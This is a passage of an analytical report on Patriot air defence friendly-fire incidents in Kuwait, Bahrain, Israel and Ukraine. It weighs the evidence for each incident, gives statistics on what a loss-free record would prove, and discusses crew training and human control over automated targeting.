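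The defence publisher Janes reports that Iranian pilots claimed to have bombed Camp Buehring in northern Kuwait after flying in below 50 feet. They said the raid confused the Kuwaitis so much that one of the Kuwaiti fighters shot down the F-15s. The pilots had a strong motive to boast and may have taken the detail about the fighter from the news, so their claim adds little evidence.

Patriot was therefore probably not involved, although no official finding on which weapon was used seems to be public. If investigators later blame a Kuwaiti Patriot, the loss would raise questions about the equipment and its IFF, though the crew that fired it would not have been American.

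The incident bears on the wider problem of identification. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, a Czech summary of the Journal's report, says investigators were checking whether the jets' identification equipment had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned American routes, and whether the two forces could talk to each other. The large number of radar frequencies and jamming signals may also have disrupted military communications. Investigators asked similar questions about the Tornado in 2003. If the Journal is right, each decision to fire was also made by a person, a pilot with a cockpit view of the sky. Requiring a person's consent to fire does not help much when that person is wrong about which aircraft are hostile.

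The Kuwaitis also had reason to fire quickly. On 1 March an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. The Army's report on the strike, described in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), found that radar and other defences had not detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded. Kuwait's defences missed this drone and shot down three friendly jets within about a day. After such a miss, crews are likely to require less evidence before they shoot, which raises the risk to friendly aircraft.

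In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg had made the same kind of mistake, shooting down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The ship did not use Patriot either, but the investigators' diagnosis was close to that of 2003.

### The blast in Bahrain

Early on 9 March 2026, an explosion in the Mahazza neighbourhood on Sitra, an island in Bahrain, injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. Iran attacked the island's oil refinery the same night.

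The official accounts of the 9 March incident in Bahrain changed. That day, Central Command wrote on X that an Iranian drone had struck the neighbourhood, and called the claim that a US Patriot had missed its target and hit the area a "LIE" (IBTimes UK, *Bahrain Missile Strike Report Challenges Iran Blame, Suggests US-Operated Patriot Missile*). Twelve days later, Bahrain told Reuters that a Patriot had been involved, a reversal first reported in *Exclusive-Bahrain cites Patriot interception in March 9 Iranian drone incident* (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026). Bahrain's spokesman said the missile had intercepted an Iranian drone in the air, and that neither the drone nor the interceptor had caused the damage by hitting the ground. This does not fit well with Central Command's account. Bahrain would not say whose battery had fired, and neither government produced evidence of a drone.

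A Patriot's involvement is therefore confirmed. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), three researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, conclude with "moderate-to-high confidence" in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* that the crew was American. They started from a video filmed in the town of Riffa, about a kilometre from a Patriot site. In it, an interceptor flies low over the rooftops and disappears behind a building, and a flash follows 1.3 seconds later. The trail of an earlier interceptor, which had climbed steeply, is still visible.

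The researchers matched the view to a street in Riffa and the damage to streets in Mahazza. The missile's path, traced back from the damaged streets, leads to the Patriot site about seven kilometres south-west. Debris hit a second spot 120 metres beyond the main damage, in line with the battery, as it would if a missile from Riffa had exploded overhead.

The video runs for 19 seconds after the flash and ends before the sound of the explosion reaches the microphone. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so the explosion was at least about 6.5 kilometres away, which is consistent with Mahazza. *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Military Times, reports that an audio specialist consulted by Reuters also supported the approximate location and that a forensic expert found no obvious sign that the video was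 fake.

Lewis and colleagues compared satellite images to determine who ran the battery. The Riffa site has held Patriots since at least August 2009, while Bahrain received its own only in 2024. Like the American site at Al Udeid, the Riffa site has unpaved roads and protective walls but no permanent buildings. The two sites that the researchers identify as Bahraini have paved roads, munitions bunkers and mosques, and they account for both of the batteries Bahrain bought. This is strong circumstantial evidence that Americans ran the Riffa battery. Two targeting experts and a Patriot researcher who saw the analysis for Reuters found no reason to dispute it. The finding remains probable because neither government has confirmed that the crew was American.

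The cause is less certain. The interceptor may have hit a low-flying drone, as Bahrain maintains, causing both to explode above the houses, or it may have exploded without hitting anything. Lewis and colleagues think the second is more likely, because nobody has shown drone debris from the neighbourhood and the damage is consistent with a Patriot's warhead and possibly some leftover propellant exploding. They think the missile was a PAC-2, whose warhead weighs about 90 kilograms.

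Unlike the 2003 shootdowns, the blast involved no friendly aircraft, whether or not there was a drone. If there was a drone, the crew identified it correctly, and the mistake, if it was one, was to shoot so low over a residential area, which the researchers call "irresponsible". If there was no drone, the crew may have fired at a false track, or a missile may have failed during a sound engagement. Only the battery's own data could show which happened, and neither government has published them. It is also unknown who authorised the shot.

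Months later, on 21 November 2026, *Interceptor missile falls in Bahrain* (Israel National News, 2026) relayed a similar report that an interceptor had come down in a residential neighbourhood after sirens. Without the missile's type or owner, the incident cannot be counted for or against Patriot. Iran was still attacking Bahrain at the time, and *Two injured, one critically, in Iranian attack on industrial plant in Bahrain* (Mostafa, 2026) describes one such attack.

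### The list of American losses

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) is the fullest public list of losses up to early October 2026. It covers 81 American aircraft lost or damaged since 28 February. It attributes only the three F-15Es over Kuwait to friendly fire, and no entry mentions Patriot.

This is good evidence that no American Patriot shot down a crewed American jet. Such a loss is hard to hide because it leaves wreckage and usually survivors or families, and the only other F-15E that the list records as destroyed went down over Iran. It is weaker evidence about drones. At least 45 MQ-9 Reapers make up more than half of the list's total, but those losses are sourced to unnamed officials and the list does not give the cause of each one, so a friendly missile could have shot down a Reaper. The list also omits small drones and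 other countries' aircraft.

The service compiles the list from news reports and official statements. It has no access to classified damage assessments, as Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) noted about an earlier version. Near misses, such as a Patriot radar's lock on an F-16 in 2003, would not appear.

The same list also includes Iranian attacks that damaged five tanker aircraft on the ground at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia and scored a direct hit on an E-3 radar plane there. The list does not identify the defences covering the base. But a force could avoid friendly fire by hardly shooting, and it would then lose aircraft and lives on the ground to enemy attacks.

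### What a clean record would prove

Even if American Patriots have not shot down a friendly aircraft since 2003, that would not show that the changes worked unless shootdowns would otherwise have been likely. That likelihood depends on how many friendly aircraft flew past the batteries.

The two losses of 2003 occurred in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in 20,500. If every sortie has the same independent chance *p* of a shootdown, the chance of flying *n* sorties without a loss is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold for a surprising result, when *np* is about 3. After *n* sorties without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the shootdown rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

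*n* must be at least 3 × 20,500, or 61,500, to bring that bound down to the 2003 rate. A result from a smaller *n* would be compatible with no improvement.

| Comparable sorties without a shootdown | Chance of this if the 2003 rate still held | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 61% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 20,500 | 37% | 1 in 6,800 |
| 41,000 | 14% | 1 in 13,700 |
| 61,500 | 5% | 1 in 20,500 |
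| 142,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 47,000 |

Even if the Army had changed nothing, a second campaign the size of the 2003 invasion would have about a one-in-seven chance of passing without a loss.

The figure of 61,500 is also too low, because it treats the 2003 rate as known. That rate rests on only two losses, which by the standard method for rare events are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 5,700 and one in 169,000. The rate observed during the invasion may have been high by chance. A fairer test is to assume that the rate never changed and calculate the chance that both losses would fall in the first 41,000 sorties and none in the *n* that followed. That chance is (41,000/(41,000 + *n*))², which drops to 5% only when *n* reaches about 142,000.

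These totals include only sorties comparable to those endangered in 2003, when friendly aircraft flew within reach of Patriot batteries whose crews expected missiles and could fire at a track labelled as one. A jet that returns to Kuwait past an American battery on missile alert counts, even if the crew is not allowed to fire at aircraft, because the batteries of 2003 had no anti-aircraft role either. The totals exclude jets that fly from a carrier to Iran and back without coming within range, peacetime training flights past batteries with their launchers in standby, and the flights moved out of the way before the attack on Al Udeid. Saudi jets that pass Saudi batteries should be counted separately.

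The 41,000 sorties of 2003 were not filtered this way, and many may never have come near a Patriot. If only half did, the true rate was one in 10,250 exposed sorties, and the simpler test would need 30,750 clean exposed sorties. Either way of counting is reasonable if it is used for both wars. Comparing every American sortie of 2026 with only the exposed sorties of 2003 would make Patriot look much safer than it is.

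The Congressional Research Service gives no total for sorties in 2026 or for flights that passed an American battery. The DOD Inspector General published a report on the war in September, covering the months to 30 June, but someone would still have to break down any total in such a document by route, date and battery. Until then, a clean record in 2026 is encouraging but proves little. The assumption that sorties are independent is also shaky, because a single error can bring down several aircraft. One pilot apparently shot down three over Kuwait by mistake, and one wrong software label could do the same to a formation.

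Even 142,000 sorties without a loss would not show which change was responsible, because better software, a consent control, trained judgment or a ban on firing at aircraft could each produce that result. For example, no losses followed the emergency order of April 2003, when the earlier rate implied about two. At that rate, chance alone would produce zero losses about 14% of the time, so there is no statistical proof that even this very strict order worked.

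Near misses would be much more informative. Each time Patriot labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, the battery's computer should have a record of the track and of what the crew did. If the software made 200 such errors in the 2026 war and crews refused to fire every time, then consent and training worked. If it made none, the engineers had fixed the problem and the crews remain untested. The services could count these events, but they have published no figures.

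## Patriot in Israel and Ukraine, 2014 to 2026

Israel and Ukraine have both fired Patriot missiles at aircraft and drones. American commanders tightened control over firing at these targets after 2003. Israeli and Ukrainian crews, like those in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, had their own rules, so their record is evidence about the equipment and about general principles, such as who should decide to fire, but only indirect evidence about the American reforms.

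### Israel's shots at Syrian aircraft

The CSIS profile of Patriot lists nine targets that Israeli batteries engaged between 2014 and 2018. The batteries shot down two Hamas drones, four Syrian drones and two Syrian jets, and missed a small drone from Syria in 2016. Israeli fighters also fired at that drone and missed.

Most of these shots resulted from the civil war in Syria. FlightGlobal reported that Israel mainly feared a suicide attack by an armed group using a captured Syrian air force plane. It also reported that the Israeli air force had adopted a "zero time reaction" posture, with some squadrons at immediate readiness around the clock. According to Ynet, the military had a standing order to intercept Syrian aircraft that crossed the ceasefire line on the Golan Heights. With the response set in advance, commanders only had to establish that a track was Syrian and had crossed the line.

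On the morning of 23 September 2014, a Syrian Su-24 attack aircraft crossed into Israeli-held airspace. Ynet reported that air defence units had tracked it from Damascus and put a Patriot battery on alert as it approached. A senior air force official quoted in Lappin's *Rebels release purported footage of Syrian warplane shot down by IAF missile* said the jet was 800 metres inside Israeli territory when the air force decided to shoot. At 200 metres a second, a jet flying straight in would have covered that distance in four seconds, so commanders must have done nearly all of their thinking before it crossed.

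Lappin counts 80 seconds from the decision. The Algemeiner's *Israel Downs Syrian Jet in Golan Heights*, citing Israel Radio, counts them from when the air force identified the jet to when the missile hit it, by which time the jet was heading back towards Syria. Either way, the Israelis had about as long as the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, if the British estimate of one minute is right. The main difference was that the Israelis had watched the Su-24 fly from Damascus, while the American battery had little more than a symbol on its screen.

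The Israelis could also fire without knowing the aircraft's exact type. Israel's army radio at first called the jet a MiG-21, according to DW's *Israel downs Syrian warplane* (2014). The radio station itself may have made the mistake, but the standing order applied to either type.

Identification was more delicate in July 2018, because Russian aircraft were also operating over Syria. Israel fired two Patriots at a Sukhoi jet that had flown about 1.6 kilometres into airspace it controlled. DW's *Israel shoots down Syrian fighter jet 'in Israeli airspace'* (2018) reports that a military spokesman said the plane was Syrian, not Russian, and that Israel had monitored it since it left the T4 air base in central Syria. Knowing where the flight began again helped Israel identify the plane when its last few seconds of flight could not.

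In Israel the air force runs both the fighters and the Patriots, so an Israeli commander did not have to ask another service to identify an aircraft, whereas an American Patriot battalion must. In a statement quoted by Airforce Technology, the Israeli air force said soldiers of its Aerial Defense Division shot down the Su-24. It called its decision-making "a regulated and frequently drilled procedure", according to *Amid instability in Syria, Israel firm with red lines* (2014). Neither account names the officer who gave the order or describes the battery's engagement mode.

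The Israeli record supports keeping the authority to fire on aircraft at a higher level of command, as American doctrine normally does, at least where other sensors have tracked the target and commanders have agreed on the rule. It provides very little evidence about the error behind the 2003 shootdowns, because the Israelis had recognised their targets as aircraft and drones.

CSIS lists no friendly aircraft among the targets of Israel's Patriot batteries. Like the American record in the Gulf, this is weak evidence that friendly aircraft are safe, because counts of near misses and of friendly flights past batteries on alert do not seem to be public.

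In 2024 Israel announced that it would retire its Patriots and rely on newer systems. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in September 2025 that a Patriot system from Israel was operating in Ukraine.

### Ten weeks at Fort Sill

The first Ukrainian crews trained at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, between January and April 2023. An American battalion gave them a ten-week course, according to DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD Training of Ukrainian Armed Forces* (2024). Defense News described the Patriot school's programme as normally taking two years. The Army's own courses for console operators and officers lasted only about 18 to 20 weeks, so the two-year figure presumably includes more than the basic course.

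The Ukrainians also worked longer days, from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., six days a week, according to Militarnyi's *The Ukrainian military is completing its training on the Patriot SAM systems*. That comes to 660 hours over ten weeks, including breaks, compared with 800 hours for a 20-week course at 40 hours a week. The gap between the two courses is therefore much smaller in hours than in weeks.

The Army saved more time by training Ukrainians in separate specialties. Carberry's *Ukrainians a ‘Quick Study’ on Patriot System; U.S. Army Taking Notes* describes simultaneous courses on managing the air battle, operating the launchers, and maintaining the radar, control station and launchers. When Hawley's team examined the American operators' course in 2006, more than half of it covered maintenance. A Ukrainian who specialised in the air battle may therefore have had more instruction in it than an American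 operator did.

About 20 instructors and nearly as many interpreters taught 65 soldiers hand-picked by Ukraine. The soldiers were aged 19 to 67, and many had been skilled engineers before the war. They already understood how to layer defences against cruise missiles, ballistic missiles, drones and aircraft, and Ukraine had long operated the Soviet-designed S-300, which does a similar job to Patriot.

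The instructors began with a standard script, but the Ukrainians soon began designing their own scenarios based on tactics they had seen Russia use. They also changed some of the crew positions. A leader at Fort Sill told Carberry that Patriot gave the Ukrainians "a lot more assistance in determining when to engage" than their older systems, which required more manual calculation and judgment. He meant this as praise, but the same feature had worried Hawley, because operators may come to rely on the system's help instead of deciding for themselves.

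By 30 March all 65 Ukrainians had finished training in the United States and gone to Europe, according to European Pravda's *Ukrainian military personnel complete Patriot training in the US* (2023). They joined other Ukrainians who had trained there, and the combined crews practised with equipment donated by the United States, Germany and the Netherlands before taking it to Ukraine.

The Pentagon's auditors concluded that the trainees were proficient in operating and maintaining Patriot, and made no recommendations about the course. Their public summary does not describe the test the soldiers passed, so it is unclear whether anyone checked that they would hold their fire on a misidentified friendly aircraft. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviewed American training of Ukrainian forces more generally, recommended that the Pentagon document how it assessed such training.

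### Missiles, drones and friendly fighters

The first reported Patriot intercept of a Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile, came on 4 May 2023, soon after the system arrived in Ukraine. Twelve days later the Ukrainian air force claimed to have shot down six more in a single attack on Kyiv, during which a Patriot battery suffered minor damage. Defense One (2024) reported that Patriots shot down all of the more than 30 ballistic missiles Russia fired at the capital that summer.

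By contrast, between 28 April and 5 May 2026, Ukraine stopped only about one of 17 Iskander-M ballistic missiles, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, which blamed a shortage of Patriot systems and interceptors. This figure cannot be compared directly with the earlier one, because it covers the whole country rather than one well-defended city. The figures also do not show that crews had become worse. Interception rates are a poor measure of training because even a skilled crew cannot stop anything once its battery has run out of missiles.

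The shortage also limited what Ukraine could use Patriot for. *Four Years On* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes Patriot and the European SAMP/T as Ukraine's only effective defences against ballistic missiles. Patriot's two main interceptors were scarce worldwide after the war with Iran. Ukraine wanted the PAC-3 MSE for ballistic missiles and the PAC-2 GEM-T for aircraft at long range. Russia was sending hundreds of cheap drones in a single attack, and most of those Ukraine destroyed fell to guns, small missiles and interceptor drones.

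Patriot has had a smaller role against crewed aircraft. Ukrainian officials credited it with shooting down Russian planes and helicopters over Russia's Bryansk region in May 2023. Such shots carry little risk of friendly fire because a crewed aircraft deep inside Russian airspace is very unlikely to be Ukrainian.

The risk has grown over Ukraine itself. RUSI reports that by 2026 Ukraine's F-16s and French-built Mirages were flying mostly air defence missions, alongside older Soviet-designed fighters. They were targeting the same cruise missiles and drones as the batteries on the ground. The F-16s alone had destroyed well over 2,500 drones, and helicopters and volunteer-flown planes with machine guns also took part.

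An air force can separate its fighters and missiles by area, height or time, or it can let them mix and rely on electronic identification and shared tracks. Ukraine does not publish its procedures, but in 2024 its electronic methods were weak. Several sources told Breaking Defense that neither the fighters nor the ground units used IFF during these missions (*Ukraine’s lost F-16*, 2024). The practice began early in the war, when both sides flew some of the same types of aircraft and Ukrainians worried about confusing them, and it continued after the F-16s arrived.

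Without IFF, crews would have had to depend on agreed routes and zones, and on talking to each other. That can work if everyone keeps to the plan, but a pilot chasing a cruise missile may have to follow it outside those routes and zones.

### The F-16 lost on 26 August 2024

Ukraine's first F-16s arrived at the start of August 2024. On 26 August, several of them flew alongside Patriot and other batteries against a large Russian missile and drone attack. The Ukrainian General Staff said the F-16s shot down four cruise missiles, and that controllers then lost contact with one jet as it approached its next target. The jet crashed, killing its pilot, Oleksii Mes. The General Staff did not give a cause.

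Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, publicly blamed a Patriot for the crash of a Ukrainian F-16 that killed its pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukrainian F-16 Crashes in Combat, Killing Pilot* quotes her claim that it happened "due to a lack of coordination between units" and notes that nobody had presented evidence for it. She cited unnamed sources (Michigan Public, 2024). Bukvy's *Ukrainian air force chief responds to MP’s misleading F-16 crash claims* reports that she also alleged at least three such incidents and said the military had covered them up by blaming Russia.

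The air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, accused her of defaming his service and American arms makers, and promised that the inquiry would establish what had happened. The air force did not directly deny that a Patriot had hit the jet. Zelensky dismissed Oleshchuk within days. The timing suggests that the dismissal was connected with the crash, but is not evidence of what caused the crash.

Foreign officials disagreed about whether a Patriot had hit the F-16. On 30 August the New York Times cited a Western official, briefed on the preliminary inquiry, who said there were indications of a Patriot hit, according to Charter 97's *F-16 In Ukraine Could Have Been Shot Down By Patriot Friendly Fire*. The next day the same newspaper cited two senior American military officials who thought friendly fire unlikely, while the Telegraph reported that the early investigation pointed to a Patriot (The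 Kyiv Independent, 2024). All of these officials were anonymous. The reports of a Patriot hit may all come from the same preliminary inquiry, in which case they count as a single piece of evidence.

Breaking Defense's sources offered another explanation, that Mes flew through the debris of a just-destroyed Russian missile. A defence industry executive said Ukraine had already lost four fighters that way. The article lists five earlier losses, all between March 2022 and March 2023, with vague official explanations that might fit. Patriot reached Ukraine only in April 2023, so it cannot have caused any of them. If the executive is right, intercepting missiles at close range is dangerous for a pilot even when no Patriot is nearby.

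The debris and friendly-fire explanations are also hard to separate. A Patriot might have destroyed the missile whose debris hit the F-16, or a Patriot missile fired at a cruise missile might have hit the F-16 as it closed in on the same target. In either case, the crew would have chosen a real target, and the failure would have been sending a fighter and a battery after the same missile.

The best-known explanation for a Patriot hit came six months later, in a Wall Street Journal opinion column. Oliynyk (2025), in *WSJ*, summarises the column's argument that the Patriots given to Ukraine had no access to the Link 16 data network. Dariia Kaleniuk, a Ukrainian campaigner, told the columnist that the suppliers had left the batteries disconnected because nobody then expected Ukraine to receive F-16s. She said "that was not fixed" when the jets were promised. The Pentagon would not comment on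 how it had configured the weapons. Unnamed sources said the problem was being corrected.

A missing Link 16 connection would make a mistake more likely, because the crew could not see the F-16's reported position, but it does not prove that a crew made one. The column also does not describe how Ukraine was keeping its jets and batteries apart without the network, or show whether that method failed on 26 August.

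The published explanations also contradict each other. In July 2026 Focus' *Падіння F-16* ("the crash of the F-16") repeated that Western investigators had provisionally blamed a possible problem with Patriot's IFF. But Breaking Defense was told that neither the jets nor the batteries were using IFF, in which case a fault in it could have made no difference. Both versions may be loose retellings of a simpler claim, that the battery had no electronic way to recognise the jet. Focus also dates the crash to August 2025, a year late, so its account needs caution.

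Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation opened a criminal inquiry. It ordered 11 forensic examinations, including one of the jet's flight recorder data, according to Ukrinform's *SBI investigating circumstances of F-16 crash*. A later report, 112.ua's *F-16 Crash in Ukraine*, said the examinations were unfinished but stated as fact that a Patriot had shot the aircraft down.

The extent of American involvement is unclear. The Ukrainian air force said in August 2024 that US experts had joined the investigation. In September General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, said the Americans had offered help and would see whether Ukraine accepted it. The Pentagon said only that Ukraine was leading the investigation (Ukrinform).

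By late 2026, more than two years after the crash, no final result seems to be public. It remains unproved that a Patriot fired at the F-16 or hit it. The battery's stored data should show what the crew saw and did, and damage to the wreckage might show whether a Patriot warhead or Russian debris hit the aircraft, but neither has been published. The air force also listed a technical fault and pilot error among the possible causes. A technical fault has not been ruled out, and an unnamed source told reporters that the armed forces did not believe pilot error was the cause.

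Even if a Patriot hit were confirmed, its implications would depend on how it happened. If the software had labelled the F-16 as a missile, US batteries might have the same fault and endanger American pilots too. If the crew had fired at an unidentified aircraft without IFF or Link 16, the loss would be due more to the decision to fly fighters near a battery that could not recognise them than to a software fault.

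Ukraine lost another F-16 in the Poltava region on 29 July 2026, and the pilot ejected. *State Bureau of Investigation is establishing causes of F-16 fighter jet crash* (2026) reports that the bureau began an inquiry. The bureau's first statements do not mention Patriot.

### Weeks of instruction and years of expertise

The Ukrainian crews' quick success appears to contradict Hawley, who argued that Patriot operators need years to become experts. His team estimated that this takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, more than seven times what the course at Fort Sill provided.

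But that estimate was for beginners, and most of these soldiers do not seem to have been beginners. An operator who had spent three years on an S-300 full-time would have arrived with about 6,000 hours of air defence experience. He would have needed to learn a new console and new missiles, but he would already have known how cruise missiles and strike aircraft behave.

His earlier system may even have prepared him better than Patriot would have. Hawley's team doubted that novices could develop skill on equipment that automated most of the work. Ukrainians who had made the same calculations by hand would be more likely to notice when the computer's answer looked wrong. They would still need to learn Patriot's weaknesses, such as the conditions in which it reports false missiles. Public accounts of the course do not record whether their instructors taught these.

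Crews then went straight into combat and got far more practice than an American unit could. Russia launched several large attacks a week through most of 2025 and 2026, according to RUSI. A crew learns within minutes whether it has stopped a missile, so it gets quick feedback on its speed and its choice of interceptor. It gets much less feedback on identification if nearly all the missile symbols it sees represent real missiles.

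In 2023, nearly all the apparent missiles were real. Friendly flights had vastly outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq, but the batteries around Kyiv faced many ballistic missiles and had few friendly aircraft to worry about. Reacting slowly there was usually more dangerous than trusting a false alarm. The summer's intercepts show that Ukrainian crews could operate the system quickly and well, but not that they could pick out a false missile track among friendly flights, the skill Hawley thought took so long to acquire.

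There is therefore little real conflict, although the Ukrainian case is evidence against judging crews by the length of their course. A Fort Sill leader concluded that the Army might train people more quickly when it moves them to new systems. That is reasonable for soldiers who already know air defence, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a new lieutenant, who lacks the Ukrainian crews' years of experience with the S-300.

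Experience also cannot make up for information the crew lacks. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts argue that an operator can meaningfully control such a weapon only if he understands how it chooses targets, knows enough about the surrounding situation, and can question its choices. They call rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea". After years of war, a Ukrainian operator might understand how Patriot chooses targets and be able to question its choices, but still not know, without Link 16 or IFF, that a track is an F-16.

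That gap matters more each year because the mix of aircraft over Ukraine has changed greatly since 2023. RUSI expects Swedish Gripen fighters to arrive in early 2027, which will give crews another friendly type to recognise during attacks that already include hundreds of drones.
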